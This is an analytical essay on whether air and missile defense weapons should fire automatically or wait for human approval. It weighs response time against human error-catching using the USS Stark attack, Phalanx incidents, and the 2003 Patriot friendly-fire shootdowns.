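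Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, found a similar pattern when they modeled an autonomous weapon with a human operator. When the machine was more than twice as sensitive as the person, the person accounted for less than 20% of the variation in the final decisions. Per-shot approval and veto control gave identical results because the model did not include time.

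In the earlier example, a person checked a much more accurate algorithm and refused two of the ten real targets. By the break-even rule, that check is worthwhile unless a missed threat is nearly five times as harmful as a false engagement. But if the algorithm's scores follow bell curves, a stricter threshold would remove as many false targets while losing fewer than one in 20 real threats. Designers should therefore compare approval with a better-tuned machine as well as with the machine at its current setting.

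The best argument for an independent check is that a stricter threshold does not remove errors the machine makes with high confidence, the kind of error that brittle software tends to produce in unfamiliar conditions.

Sorkin and Woods also found that designers usually choose the threshold that would be best if the alarm worked alone, and that this is not the best threshold for the alarm and the operator together. They argued that taking the operator's workload into account when setting it could produce large gains.

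The quality of the check also depends on who does it and how. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 West Point cadets to identify a target, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than similar members of the public. It may also help if people form their own view before they see the machine's. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 41,000 human decisions in ten datasets on subjects such as medical diagnosis and fake videos. When people were right at first and the AI contradicted them, they kept their answer 80% of the time. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they took its advice only 34% of the time. A weapon operator who rejected correct advice in this way would refuse shots at real threats.

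### How far to trust the numbers

Eleven engagements are a tiny sample. If they were a random draw from many similar campaigns, the true share of false targets could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 52% (a 95% confidence interval). With the other assumptions unchanged, the break-even share of real threats lost to approval would range from about 1 in 86 to more than half. One fewer shootdown of a false target would have halved the break-even share to 1 in 18.

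The totals also cover only the shots that units fired. If crews stopped other false engagements, the computer's real error rate was higher. Crews probably stopped few, since Major General Vane complained of their "absolute trust in automation". The values of c and m are also assumptions, because the campaign was not an experiment comparing Patriot with and without per-shot approval.

F and L are judgments, and reasonable people could set them very differently. A ballistic missile might land in empty desert or hit a crowded base, and in 2003 the coalition feared that Iraqi missiles might carry chemical warheads. On the 2003 totals, a commander who expects approval to let through 1 in 20 real threats and prevent half of the false engagements should want it only if a missed missile is less than about 2.2 times as bad as a mistaken shootdown.

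A false engagement can also cause later losses. Two days after Patriot shot down the Tornado, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a hostile radar was targeting him and fired a missile at what turned out to be a Patriot battery. Cummings and colleagues don't say whether the earlier shootdown affected his decision, but pilots who fear their own side's air defenses have a reason to shoot first. If a false engagement leads commanders to take a battery out of service, F should include the missiles that the battery would have stopped. If that is one missile, F doubles in the worked example, and the limit rises from 1 in 9 to 2 in 9.

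Patriot's computer mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A real one that got through could have destroyed the battery's radar and left the area open to later attacks, so L would also be larger than the damage from one missile.

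## Whether there is time to ask: the USS Stark and close-in guns

Using the break-even rule requires a value for m, the share of real threats missed because a human must approve firing. The part caused by delay is easiest to estimate for a ship under missile attack, because the curve of the earth limits how much time the crew has to respond.

### The seconds a ship has

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a ship's radar cannot see a sea-skimming missile until it comes over the horizon. That happens at a distance of roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometers, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in meters. The 4.12 allows for the atmosphere, which bends radio waves slightly downward. A radar 20 meters above the water can first see a missile flying at 5 meters from about 28 km away. A missile traveling at 300 meters per second, a little under the speed of sound,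 covers that distance in about 93 seconds, and one traveling at 1,000 meters per second covers it in about 28 seconds.

Suppose the ship takes 10 seconds to form a track and launch an interceptor, and 5 seconds after each miss to launch another. Its interceptors average 900 meters per second and cannot hit anything closer than 2 km. These round figures are illustrative and don't describe any particular ship.

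| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| First interception, no approval | 18.8 km from the ship | 8.5 km |
| First interception, after a 10-second approval | 16.5 km | 3.8 km |
| Successive shots, no approval | 5 | 1 |
| Successive shots, one approval for the target | 5 | 1 |
| Successive shots, a new approval before each | 3 | 1 |
| Longest approval that still leaves one shot | 74 seconds | 14 seconds |

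If the operator approves the target only once, a 10-second approval shortens the distance over which the ship can engage the slower missile by about 2 km, but the ship still gets five shots. If the operator must approve every shot, the ship gets only three. With a 70% chance of hitting per shot, about 1 missile in 37 would then get through instead of 1 in 400, so m would be about 1 in 40. That is well below the limit of 1 in 9 from the 2003 Patriot example, but above the limit of 1 in 90 that applies if a missed missile is ten times as bad as a mistaken shootdown.

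The ship gets only one shot at the faster missile, with or without human approval. Approval cuts the defended depth by more than half, and if the operator takes 15 seconds instead of 10, the ship loses its only chance to use an interceptor.

Crews often have less time than the geometry allows, because a radar may not pick out a small missile as soon as it clears the horizon. In May 1987 the Navy tested an Aegis cruiser and a frigate against simulated versions of the Exocet, a French-made anti-ship missile. The *Stark Report*, a 1988 article in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine, reported that the ships sometimes lost track of the incoming missile.

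If the interceptors fail, the ship has its close-in gun. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, gives Phalanx a maximum effective range of 1,490 meters. A missile at that distance would reach the ship in 5 seconds at the slower speed and 1.5 seconds at the faster one. If an operator began a 10-second approval at that point, the missile would hit before the operator finished.

### How Phalanx works and what the crew does

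A single Phalanx mount carries out every step of an engagement, from search to cease-fire. Naval Gazing, a naval history blog, describes the sequence for the basic version. One radar searches the area around the ship and usually detects a missile at about 5.5 km. A second radar acquires the target at about 4.2 km and tracks it more precisely while the mount swings toward it. The gun opens fire at about 1.8 km. The second radar also tracks the outgoing bullets, and the computer corrects the aim until the stream meets the missile. The system then assesses whether it has destroyed the target and stops firing.

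The gun fires 3,000 rounds a minute, so each second of delay means 50 fewer rounds fired. It also needs to destroy the missile some distance away, because the debris and burning fuel keep moving toward the ship. The original specification required at least 230 yards (210 meters). As a missile travels from the gun's effective range to that distance, the gun can fire about 210 rounds at the slower missile and about 65 at the faster one.

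The crew's main job is to choose the gun's mode. In standby, the gun does not fire. In manual mode, it can find and track a target but needs approval for each shot. In automatic mode, it fires at anything that behaves like an attacking missile unless the crew vetoes it, although a captain who selects this mode is also approving its fire in advance.

A source cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* said crews could program Phalanx, in any mode, to look only for objects moving as fast as a rocket. Phalanx does not use IFF, so speed and course matter a great deal. The crew must keep the ship turned so the gun can reach the target, because the mount cannot rotate all the way around.

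The ranges for the basic version show how long an operator has to approve a shot. At the slower speed, a missile takes about 12 seconds to fly from 5.5 km to 1.8 km, and the system needs about 3 of those seconds to react, which leaves the operator about 9. If approval began at first detection and took 10 seconds, the opening burst would be delayed only until the missile was about 1.6 km away. At the faster speed, the operator would have less than one second. So manual mode is workable against some missiles even for a close-in gun, but only if an alert operator is already sitting at the console.

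### The attack on the Stark

On the evening of May 17, 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two Exocet missiles in the Persian Gulf. *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark* (Crane, 2019) reports that they killed 37 sailors and wounded 21. The United States was not at war with Iraq, which was attacking ships that traded with Iran. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation, and the Navy has since released his report with his opinions blacked out (US Navy, 2018). The report identifies the aircraft as a Mirage F-1 fighter, but according to Naval Gazing it was a converted business jet.

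The sequence below combines Sharp's findings with distances from the U.S. Naval Institute.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:15 | The captain, Glenn Brindel, tells the officer in charge of the combat center to keep a close eye on an Iraqi aircraft flying south |
| 20:50 | The Phalanx operator leaves for the toilet without telling that officer, and nobody takes his place |
| 20:58 | The ship's radar picks up the aircraft about 130 km away |
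| 21:03 | At about 80 km, the radar operator asks to send the standard radio warning; the officer replies, "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | The aircraft turns toward the ship at about 60 km, and nobody in the combat center notices |
| 21:07 | The aircraft fires its first missile from about 42 km; a lookout sees a bright light, which the crew first takes for a ship |
| 21:08 | The aircraft fires again; the crew radios two warnings and arms the launchers for chaff, the metal strips that confuse a missile's radar |
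| 21:09 | The lookout reports an incoming missile, but the report does not reach the officer in charge; the first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later |

According to the Navy's findings, Phalanx stayed in standby throughout. The U.S. Naval Institute says the crew put it into standby at 21:08. Brindel told reporters that the crew normally kept it in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile (*No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, Los Angeles Times). Standby, its mode on the night of the attack, is one step further from firing than manual.

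A slow approval did not cause the loss. Under the rules of engagement, the captain had the right and the duty to defend his ship, and the rules included the words "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." The findings record no request to fire that a superior delayed or refused, and nobody on board ordered the weapons to engage. The first hit came four minutes after the aircraft turned and about two minutes after the first launch, which is far longer than an approval takes.

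The Stark had known about the aircraft for about an hour but had poor warning of the missiles. Its electronic sensor could identify a missile's radar, but the operator had switched off the audible alarm because it went off too easily and distracted him. The automatic tracker for the air-search radar was out of order.

Most of the failures came from poor readiness. The combat center's officers assumed the jet would fly past, as Iraqi jets did almost every day. The captain and his officers did not agree on the ship's state of alert. No one was staffing the weapons control officer's position, and when someone went to fill it two minutes before impact, the ship's second-in-command was sitting in the chair. The ship held its course instead of turning to bring its weapons to bear. The missiles came in 30 degrees to the left of the bow, near the edge of the arc the gun could cover.

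Automatic mode would have let Phalanx fire without the absent operator or the missing order, but it might not have saved the ship. Phalanx had intermittently failed a test because of a badly connected wire, and the crew had not fired it since March 22. The U.S. Naval Institute thought Phalanx might have stopped both missiles if the crew had set it to automatic and turned the ship broadside. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, Sharp's report concluded that the ship's combat system could have defended it "if properly employed". Brindel disagreed, saying the radars and electronics had not worked "as advertised", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*.

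Three days earlier, an Iraqi Mirage had approached the destroyer USS Coontz. When it came within 39 miles, the crew asked the pilot to identify himself. While waiting for an answer, they turned the ship broadside, loaded a missile onto the launcher and armed the chaff. The pilot never turned toward the ship. The Coontz had people in control too, but they had started preparing early enough that a decision to fire would have taken only seconds.

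The attack on the Stark therefore supports a narrower argument than the one about speed. A weapon that waits for a person depends on someone being there, paying attention and recognizing the attack, and none of those conditions held that night. m should include these failures as well as slow reactions, but the arithmetic above leaves them out.

### What changed afterwards

Sharp's findings record that commanders changed the rules of engagement after the attack, but the findings do not include the new wording. The Navy also gave ships bound for the Gulf more quick-reaction drills, according to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare.

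Practice on at least some ships changed as well. Nine months after the attack, a missile flew near two American warships escorting a convoy in the Gulf. The Los Angeles Times' *Probe Urged in Missile Firing Near U.S. Warship* reports that one captain said he had been within a minute or so of firing an anti-aircraft missile at it, and that Phalanx was set to fire automatically if it came close. He kept the decision to fire at longer range but let the gun fire without his order in the last few seconds.

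Crews still did not leave the gun on automatic at all times. During the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri kept its four Phalanxes in standby and switched them to automatic when a missile attack began.

### What automatic fire has cost

On February 25, 1991, Iraq fired Silkworm anti-ship missiles at the Missouri as it shelled Iraqi positions. A British destroyer shot one down. The Missouri's close-in guns did not fire, according to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*. Naval Gazing reports that later analysis found the guns had been tracking and would have fired at a real threat. Automatic mode therefore worked properly by holding fire on an object that was not going to hit the ship.

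Later that day the crew of another British destroyer saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. They mistook it for a sign of a missile launch and warned the other ships. The Missouri launched chaff, which drifted between it and the frigate USS Jarrett. The Jarrett's Phalanx, already in automatic mode, locked onto the chaff and fired. About four rounds hit the Missouri.

GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, a US Defense Department account, says that the gun "malfunctioned" and that nobody was hurt, while Naval Gazing reports one slight injury. The Pentagon account also places the shooting during the real Silkworm attack, but The War Zone and Naval Gazing place it during a separate false alarm.

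The gun mistakenly fired at chaff, a cloud of metal strips, and no one on the Jarrett had to order that burst. People also made mistakes by raising the false alarm that led to the chaff and by putting the gun in automatic mode with a friendly ship two or three miles away in its line of fire. An operator who had to approve each burst might have stopped this one, but might well have approved it after just hearing that a missile was coming. The damage was small because the ships were far enough apart that the bullets had lost most of their energy, and all but one bounced off.

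A person ordered the shot in the other well-known Phalanx accident, though it is often cited as a danger of automatic weapons. On June 4, 1996, a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target past the Japanese destroyer Yugiri during an exercise west of Hawaii. The gun's radar locked onto the aircraft instead of the target, and the gun shot the plane down. Both airmen ejected, and the Yugiri's crew rescued them.

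Officials at first suspected a mechanical fault. The Japanese investigation blamed the gunnery officer, who gave the order to fire before confirming the aircraft's position, and the captain, who failed to notice the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). The gun had targeted the wrong object, but the officer was supposed to catch that error, and he had clear skies and an aircraft he knew was friendly.

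The Yugiri case is evidence against the idea that approval is a reliable safeguard, but it provides little evidence about automatic mode. At the time, Phalanx crews had little more than radar to check a target. Later versions carry a camera that lets operators see the object itself, as The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* notes.

### The Gravely's last mile

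Phalanx did not shoot down a hostile missile until January 30, 2024, more than 40 years after it entered service. That night the Houthis, the Iran-backed group that controls much of Yemen, fired an anti-ship cruise missile into the Red Sea that came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely. A senior defense official confirmed that Phalanx destroyed it (Ziezulewicz, 2024, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*).

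Tollast (2024) reported in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* that Houthi cruise missiles are thought to fly at about 1,100 km per hour. At that speed, a missile one nautical mile away is about 6 seconds from impact. American destroyers had intercepted earlier missiles at eight miles or more, according to Style Magazine's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, which leaves about 42 seconds or more.

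Supporters of automatic fire can fairly cite this as a case in which the last line of defense had no time to spare. But the official would not explain why the ship had not used its longer-range weapons, and the published accounts do not say which mode the gun was in. If the crew detected the missile late, they had little time to respond at all. If they saw it at the horizon, they had about 90 seconds, and the failure worth examining happened before the gun was used.

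Reports of other recent engagements leave out the same information. *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026) reports that the destroyer USS Spruance shot down 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles on its 2026 deployment to the Middle East, but not which weapons it used or how much the crew did. So the combat record shows that ships can stop such missiles, but not what share of the shots waited for a person to authorize them.

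### Where the time argument holds

The time argument is strongest inside the last few kilometers, and against very fast missiles that nobody detects until they come over the horizon. In those cases a person who starts deciding when the missile appears will often finish too late, and m approaches 1.

Suppose that waiting 10 seconds for approval would let every real missile through, that a person would stop half of the false engagements, that the gun never misses, and that losing a ship is as bad as a mistaken shootdown. Under the break-even rule, approval is then worthwhile only if fewer than a third of the objects that the gun would fire at are real missiles. If losing a ship is five times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 in 11.

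This helps explain why Brindel's preference for manual mode was reasonable for most of his patrol. Iraqi aircraft flew past American ships every day, and an object that Phalanx picked out near the Stark was very likely to be harmless. That became much less likely after the jet turned toward the ship, and the crew then had four minutes to change the mode. A captain can choose between manual and automatic in a few seconds, before any missile is in the air.

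The argument is much weaker for slower missiles that the ship detects at the horizon, where an operator in the example above could take more than a minute and still leave time for a shot. It is weaker still for the aircraft that carries the missile, which a ship can usually detect much sooner.

Earlier warning can also create time to ask for approval. A helicopter carrying a radar at 1,000 meters could in principle see a sea-skimming missile about 139 km away, though the radar might not detect so small an object at that distance. A missile traveling at 1,000 meters per second would take more than two minutes to arrive from there. A navy that wants a person to approve each shot at fast missiles can therefore buy sensors that detect them earlier. If it cannot afford them, it has to give approval before the missile appears.

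## Whether a person catches the machine's mistakes: Patriot in 2003

The 2003 invasion of Iraq provides the best combat evidence on c, the share of false engagements that a person stops. Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft twice, both times with people at the controls. The Stark is less useful as evidence on c because its crew never ordered a shot.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

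Patriot did its main job well. None of the nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that its batteries engaged caused damage or killed anyone on the coalition side, according to the Defense Science Board. The missiles were easier to hit because they were fairly slow and, unlike Iraq's Scuds in 1991, did not break up in flight. Their short range made them harder to hit, as did the coalition's wish to intercept them high up in case they carried chemical warheads.

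Crews achieved this with little direct control over the shots. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reports that Patriot engaged the ballistic missiles in fully automatic mode while operators monitored it. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter embedded with a Patriot battalion, interviewed a soldier in a control van shortly after a battery shot down the first Iraqi missile on March 20. According to Riggs's *Blue On Blue* (2004), the soldier had at first wondered whether the missile was real. An operator with the same doubt who had to approve the shot might have waited too long to protect the roughly 4,000 soldiers that battery was defending.

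Conditions for telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft were much worse. Patriot's job in this campaign was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but up to 40 American batteries and 22 from four allied countries were operating under a sky full of coalition aircraft. The Defense Science Board estimated that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very low error rate was likely to lead to a shootdown.

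IFF should have prevented most such errors, but the encrypted version that the coalition relied on, Mode 4, performed very poorly. Exercises had exposed the problem before the war, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the money and determination to fix it. Even if IFF had failed on only one sortie in 1,000, about 41 of the 41,000 coalition flights would have been unable to identify themselves. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, one reason for failures in earlier tests was that aircraft received so many electronic requests to identify themselves that their equipment became overloaded.

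### The Tornado

Late on March 22, 2003 (early the next morning in Kuwait), a Patriot missile struck a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq and killed both crew members. The aircraft was at about 18,000 feet and had just begun descending toward Ali Al Salem air base.

A British board of inquiry, whose findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), traced the shot to a combination of failures. The Tornado's IFF did not respond, probably because its power supply had failed without triggering a cockpit warning. Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles by a profile broad enough to cover many models from around the world, and a descending jet with no IFF reply fitted it. The radar screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew interrogated the track, got no response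 and launched in self-defense, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The crew had almost nothing else to check. Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had no data link to battalion headquarters and could reach it only by radio through a neighboring battery. The board thought the crew would probably have recognized the Tornado as friendly with a fuller view of the airspace.

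McCarthy's MIT engineering thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), placed more of the responsibility on headquarters. He doubted the crew could have used the slow radio relay to check with headquarters in time. But headquarters had let the battery operate with only one means of identifying aircraft. It had also failed to pass on, by radio if necessary, an instruction to narrow the missile profile to weapons Iraq might actually use.

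Accounts differ on whether a person fired. Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's decision to use automatic mode. According to the British board, the crew decided to engage and launched the missile. McCarthy also describes the crew as making the identification and engagement decisions. FlightGlobal reported that the missing equipment had restricted the battery to "autonomous mode", which sounds as if the weapon fired by itself, but the board used "autonomous" to mean that the battery was working without a direct link to its headquarters.

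The Ministry of Defence did not publish which mode the battery was in. It may have been in automatic mode only for ballistic missiles, since Hawley describes the batteries in the later F/A-18 shootdown as being in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode". The best available evidence indicates that a person approved the shot at the Tornado, so both human approval and the computer failed.

The crew also had time, about a minute according to the board. FlightGlobal reported slightly less and said the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks. Hawley gave less than 10 seconds in his 2007 report, but he was illustrating how little time crews have against ballistic missiles, and the computer had not classified the Tornado as a ballistic missile. The board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, so its figure is probably more reliable. A minute is 12 times the five-second pause that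 ARI proposes.

The crew learned nothing new in that minute because they had no other source of information. But the board thought that if they had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. That could have saved the aircraft even if the crew never noticed the mistake. The board did not estimate how long this would have taken, and waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile heading for the battery's radar.

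The board rejected early reports that the airmen had taken the wrong route or left their IFF off. US Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew and concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that there were several causes, including that Patriot's rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed (Caplin, 2004). The crew were therefore following their rules when they approved the shot that killed the two allied airmen.

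### The F-16 that fired back

A different kind of failure occurred on March 25, when an American F-16 attacked a Patriot radar. Government Executive reported that the battery's crew had left the system running automatically so they could take cover, and that the radar misidentified the F-16 as an enemy.

This was an early account, and the same article repeated the claim about the Tornado's route that the British board later rejected. If the account is correct, requiring approval for each launch would not have prevented the attack, because the pilot reacted to the radar lock before Patriot launched anything. An operator might have corrected the identification before the radar locked on.

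### The F/A-18 and the standby order

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders ordered launchers onto standby because they wanted a second look before Patriot fired. The batteries stayed in automatic mode, so returning a launcher to ready became an approval step the designers had not planned.

Just after midnight on April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two US Navy F/A-18s back to the carrier Kitty Hawk after a mission near Karbala in central Iraq. According to Central Command's account, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook the jet for a ballistic missile and notified the command center, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front detected the same supposed missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at that battery. The reports made the operators "increasingly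 confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

Several people checked the machine's identification, but their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because they all relied on Patriot radars and software and were looking at versions of the same error. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Riggs adds that the track looked unusually convincing because several batteries appeared to be following it and because the display showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo Battery, the unit that was about to fire.

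The tactical director, the officer running the air battle at battalion headquarters, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director wanted only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so returning a launcher to ready made it fire, and the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Two missiles launched and killed White. Riggs reports that they launched before the crew could open a display that would have shown whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft.

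Central Command's summary instead describes an order to launch two missiles. Hawley and Riggs both describe an order to make the launchers ready, and Hawley led the Army's later study of the human errors, so their version is probably closer to what happened. Central Command also says the operators mistook White's jet for a missile, while Hawley says they fired at a false track and the interceptor, which uses its own seeker in the final approach, found the jet instead. Nobody is likely to settle which account is right, because according to Riggs none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

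Human approval can catch a machine's mistake only if the person knows when they are giving it. The tactical director thought the standby order only prepared the launchers and that he would have another chance to decide whether to fire, but the order also approved the shot. In semi-automatic mode, the system would have needed a further authorization to fire after the launchers were ready.

An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch, and said he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A Central Command spokeswoman later said no disciplinary action was warranted.

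### Crews that held their fire

People caught some of the errors. About 100 miles south of Echo, Alpha Battery was tracking the other F/A-18 in White's flight. The symbol on its screen changed from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile, and the battery had orders to launch. But Alpha was farther from the apparent danger than Echo and had more time, so its officers examined the flight data and did not fire. The next day Echo's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with battalion headquarters and had the authority to fire alone, but its officers no longer trusted the system enough to act on it.

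Riggs had seen a similar near miss in Kuwait before the invasion. Soldiers at a headquarters were watching what appeared to be an incoming missile when an employee of Raytheon, the company that makes Patriot, burst in and told them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs's team that they had almost shot down a Navy F/A-18.

| Incident in 2003 | Computer's label | What people could use to check it | Result |
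|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait, before the invasion | Ballistic missile | A contractor's warning | No launch |
| Tornado, March 22 | Anti-radiation missile | One kind of IFF and about a minute | Two killed |
| F-16, March 25 | Enemy | Reportedly nobody at the console | F-16 fired on the radar |
| White's F/A-18, April 2 | Ballistic missile | Flight data that nobody had time to open | One killed |
| Second F/A-18, April 2 | Ballistic missile | Flight data and more time | No launch |
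| 15 tracks, the next day | Ballistic missiles | Recent experience of false tracks | No launch |

The cases where people held fire call for some caution because Riggs relied on unnamed Army sources for the events in April, although his team was present for the near miss in Kuwait. He writes that hundreds of false missile tracks appeared during the war. Only two ended in a shootdown, but no one has published how many of the others the crews rejected, how many disappeared on their own, and how many posed no apparent threat to a defended area.

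These cases still suggest that crews stopped more false engagements than the break-even example assumed. The campaign had only nine real missiles. If a shootdown is as bad as a missed missile (F = L) and interceptors are perfect, preventing nine false engagements would have been enough for human approval to break even, even if it had caused crews to miss every real missile. Echo's 15 tracks might reach that total alone, if the system would otherwise have fired at them all. If a missed missile is ten times as bad as a shootdown, nine prevented engagements would not justify missing even one missile.

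Whether human approval is worthwhile also depends on how Patriot labeled the target. Patriot fired at ten objects that it had labeled ballistic missiles, and nine were real. If a person would have stopped half of the false engagements, requiring approval for those targets is worthwhile only if it prevents fewer than 1 in 18 engagements of real missiles. The only object Patriot fired at after labeling it an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case can't establish an error rate, but it supports keeping automatic fire for ballistic missiles while requiring better evidence before firing at anything that might be an aircraft. This rule would not have saved White, because Patriot had labeled his jet, or the false track near it, a ballistic missile.

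### Why the check so often failed

A series of tests before the war had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified aircraft. According to Hawley, the Army assumed that operators would correct these errors but never confirmed in testing that they could. Warnings about the errors did not reach the training courses or written procedures. Developers kept looking for technical solutions, and units went on believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

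This belief had grown since the 1991 Gulf War, when the Army regarded Patriot as a great success. There had been reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war too, but Hawley writes that praise for the system led to complacency. Patriot units learned a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". An operator who delayed a shot to investigate was therefore going against the training.

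Crews who had mastered the Army's rote drills believed they were ready for combat. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with so little preparation. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the crew that shot down the Tornado had completed its training, but that training had taught it to recognize generic threats and not false alarms. Government Executive reported that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had become less able to keep track of all the aircraft around them.

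The Army made this worse by routinely giving crew positions to inexperienced soldiers. Only two operators worked in a battery's control van, and they had to follow many aircraft at once, interpret ambiguous information and decide quickly.

Patriot crews had seen the system make mistakes before the invasion. An internal Army report that Riggs describes found that a battery in Jordan had already experienced false tracks, but that nobody had told the units in Kuwait supporting the Marines. Officers in Kuwait sent their superiors daily reports about false tracks. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the tracks in the simulator, so soldiers could not practice telling them from real missiles.

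Past success can also make operators less careful. Hawley and colleagues cite experimental evidence that more reliable automation does more harm when it fails. This is plausible, because people have less reason to check automation that usually works. The battery that shot down the Tornado had intercepted a real Iraqi missile the previous day, according to FlightGlobal, so its crew had good reason to trust the next label on the screen.

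The standby order was a wartime attempt to add a chance to intervene that automatic mode lacked. But the Tornado case shows that a chance to intervene is not enough. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) defines "positive human control" as a decision to shoot, or not to shoot, that comes from conscious reasoning rather than from simply accepting the system's recommendation. The battery that shot down the Tornado had human approval to fire but not this kind of control. Alpha Battery had both, in part because its officers had time to look and used it.

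### What the mistakes cost the defense

The shootdowns also weakened the defense. After the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, their crews needed specific permission from an Air Force authority to engage, and according to Hawley a ballistic missile could often arrive before they received it. The second shootdown came roughly two weeks into the campaign, which lasted about 30 days. For the rest of the campaign, dozens of American batteries could not reliably defend against missiles that arrived too quickly for crews to get permission.

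Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage, so the restriction did not lead to a missed threat, though it easily could have if Iraq had kept firing.

The Air Force's response was a strict form of human approval, and it shows how badly approval can work when the approver is far from the weapon. The tactical director had access to the same display as the crews. A more distant authority might know more about friendly flights, but could use that knowledge only if the request arrived in time. Moving the decision to that authority made another false engagement less likely by making Patriot less likely to fire at all.

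Pilots had lost confidence too. Shortly before his death, White wrote to his mother about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries." According to his father, the only warning he and his fellow pilots had received was news of the Tornado shootdown. Nobody had told them that Patriot radars were showing friendly aircraft as missiles. An air force that must plan its routes around its own side's missiles is also less effective, though no one has measured how much.

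### Remedies and repeated errors

Most of the remedies were meant to give people better information before they approved a shot. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft and connecting Patriot more closely to other air defenses. It also wanted operators to have more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. In passages from its classified report that Hawley and colleagues quote, the board went further and recommended moving Patriot toward a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy and training crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

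Government Executive interpreted the Army's briefing as advice to operate Patriot manually, citing the instruction to avoid "autonomous fire units". If the Army used "autonomous" as the British board did, that instruction meant keeping batteries connected to headquarters and had little to do with the firing mode.

The British remedies focused on the aircraft. They included an IFF check between each aircraft and a controller after takeoff, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. FlightGlobal reported in 2004 that the RAF would fit new IFF equipment to all its Tornado GR4s by mid-2007. McCarthy later recommended that the Army reconsider letting isolated batteries operate where friendly aircraft greatly outnumber threats. These changes could reduce false engagements without slowing the decision to fire.

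According to Hawley, the Army's most important change was accepting that the system is not always right. Commanders added oversight to the firing process, and instructors used incidents like those of 2003 to teach trainees to question the computer's classification. The Army also developed new software and tested a Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters, similar to the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser. If the center worked, its staff would make the firing decision instead of two people in a van.

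Friendly-fire reports from later wars do not show whether these changes worked. Early reports blamed Kuwaiti air defenses for shooting down three American F-15Es in March 2026 (DefenseMirror, *Kuwaiti Air Defense Shoots Down Three U.S. F-15E Jets in “Friendly Fire”*, 2026). But The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) cites press reports that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible, so these losses should not be counted as Patriot errors. According to DefenseMirror, Ukraine was investigating in August 2024 whether a Patriot had shot down one of its F-16s. The cause remains unresolved.

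Hawley and his colleagues observed an Army unit that trained from late 2005 into 2006 to test the new software and the Fire Coordination Center, which were supposed to correct the problems of 2003. Simulated friendly-fire shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Crews lost tracks, matched them incorrectly and lost their network connections, as they had in Iraq.

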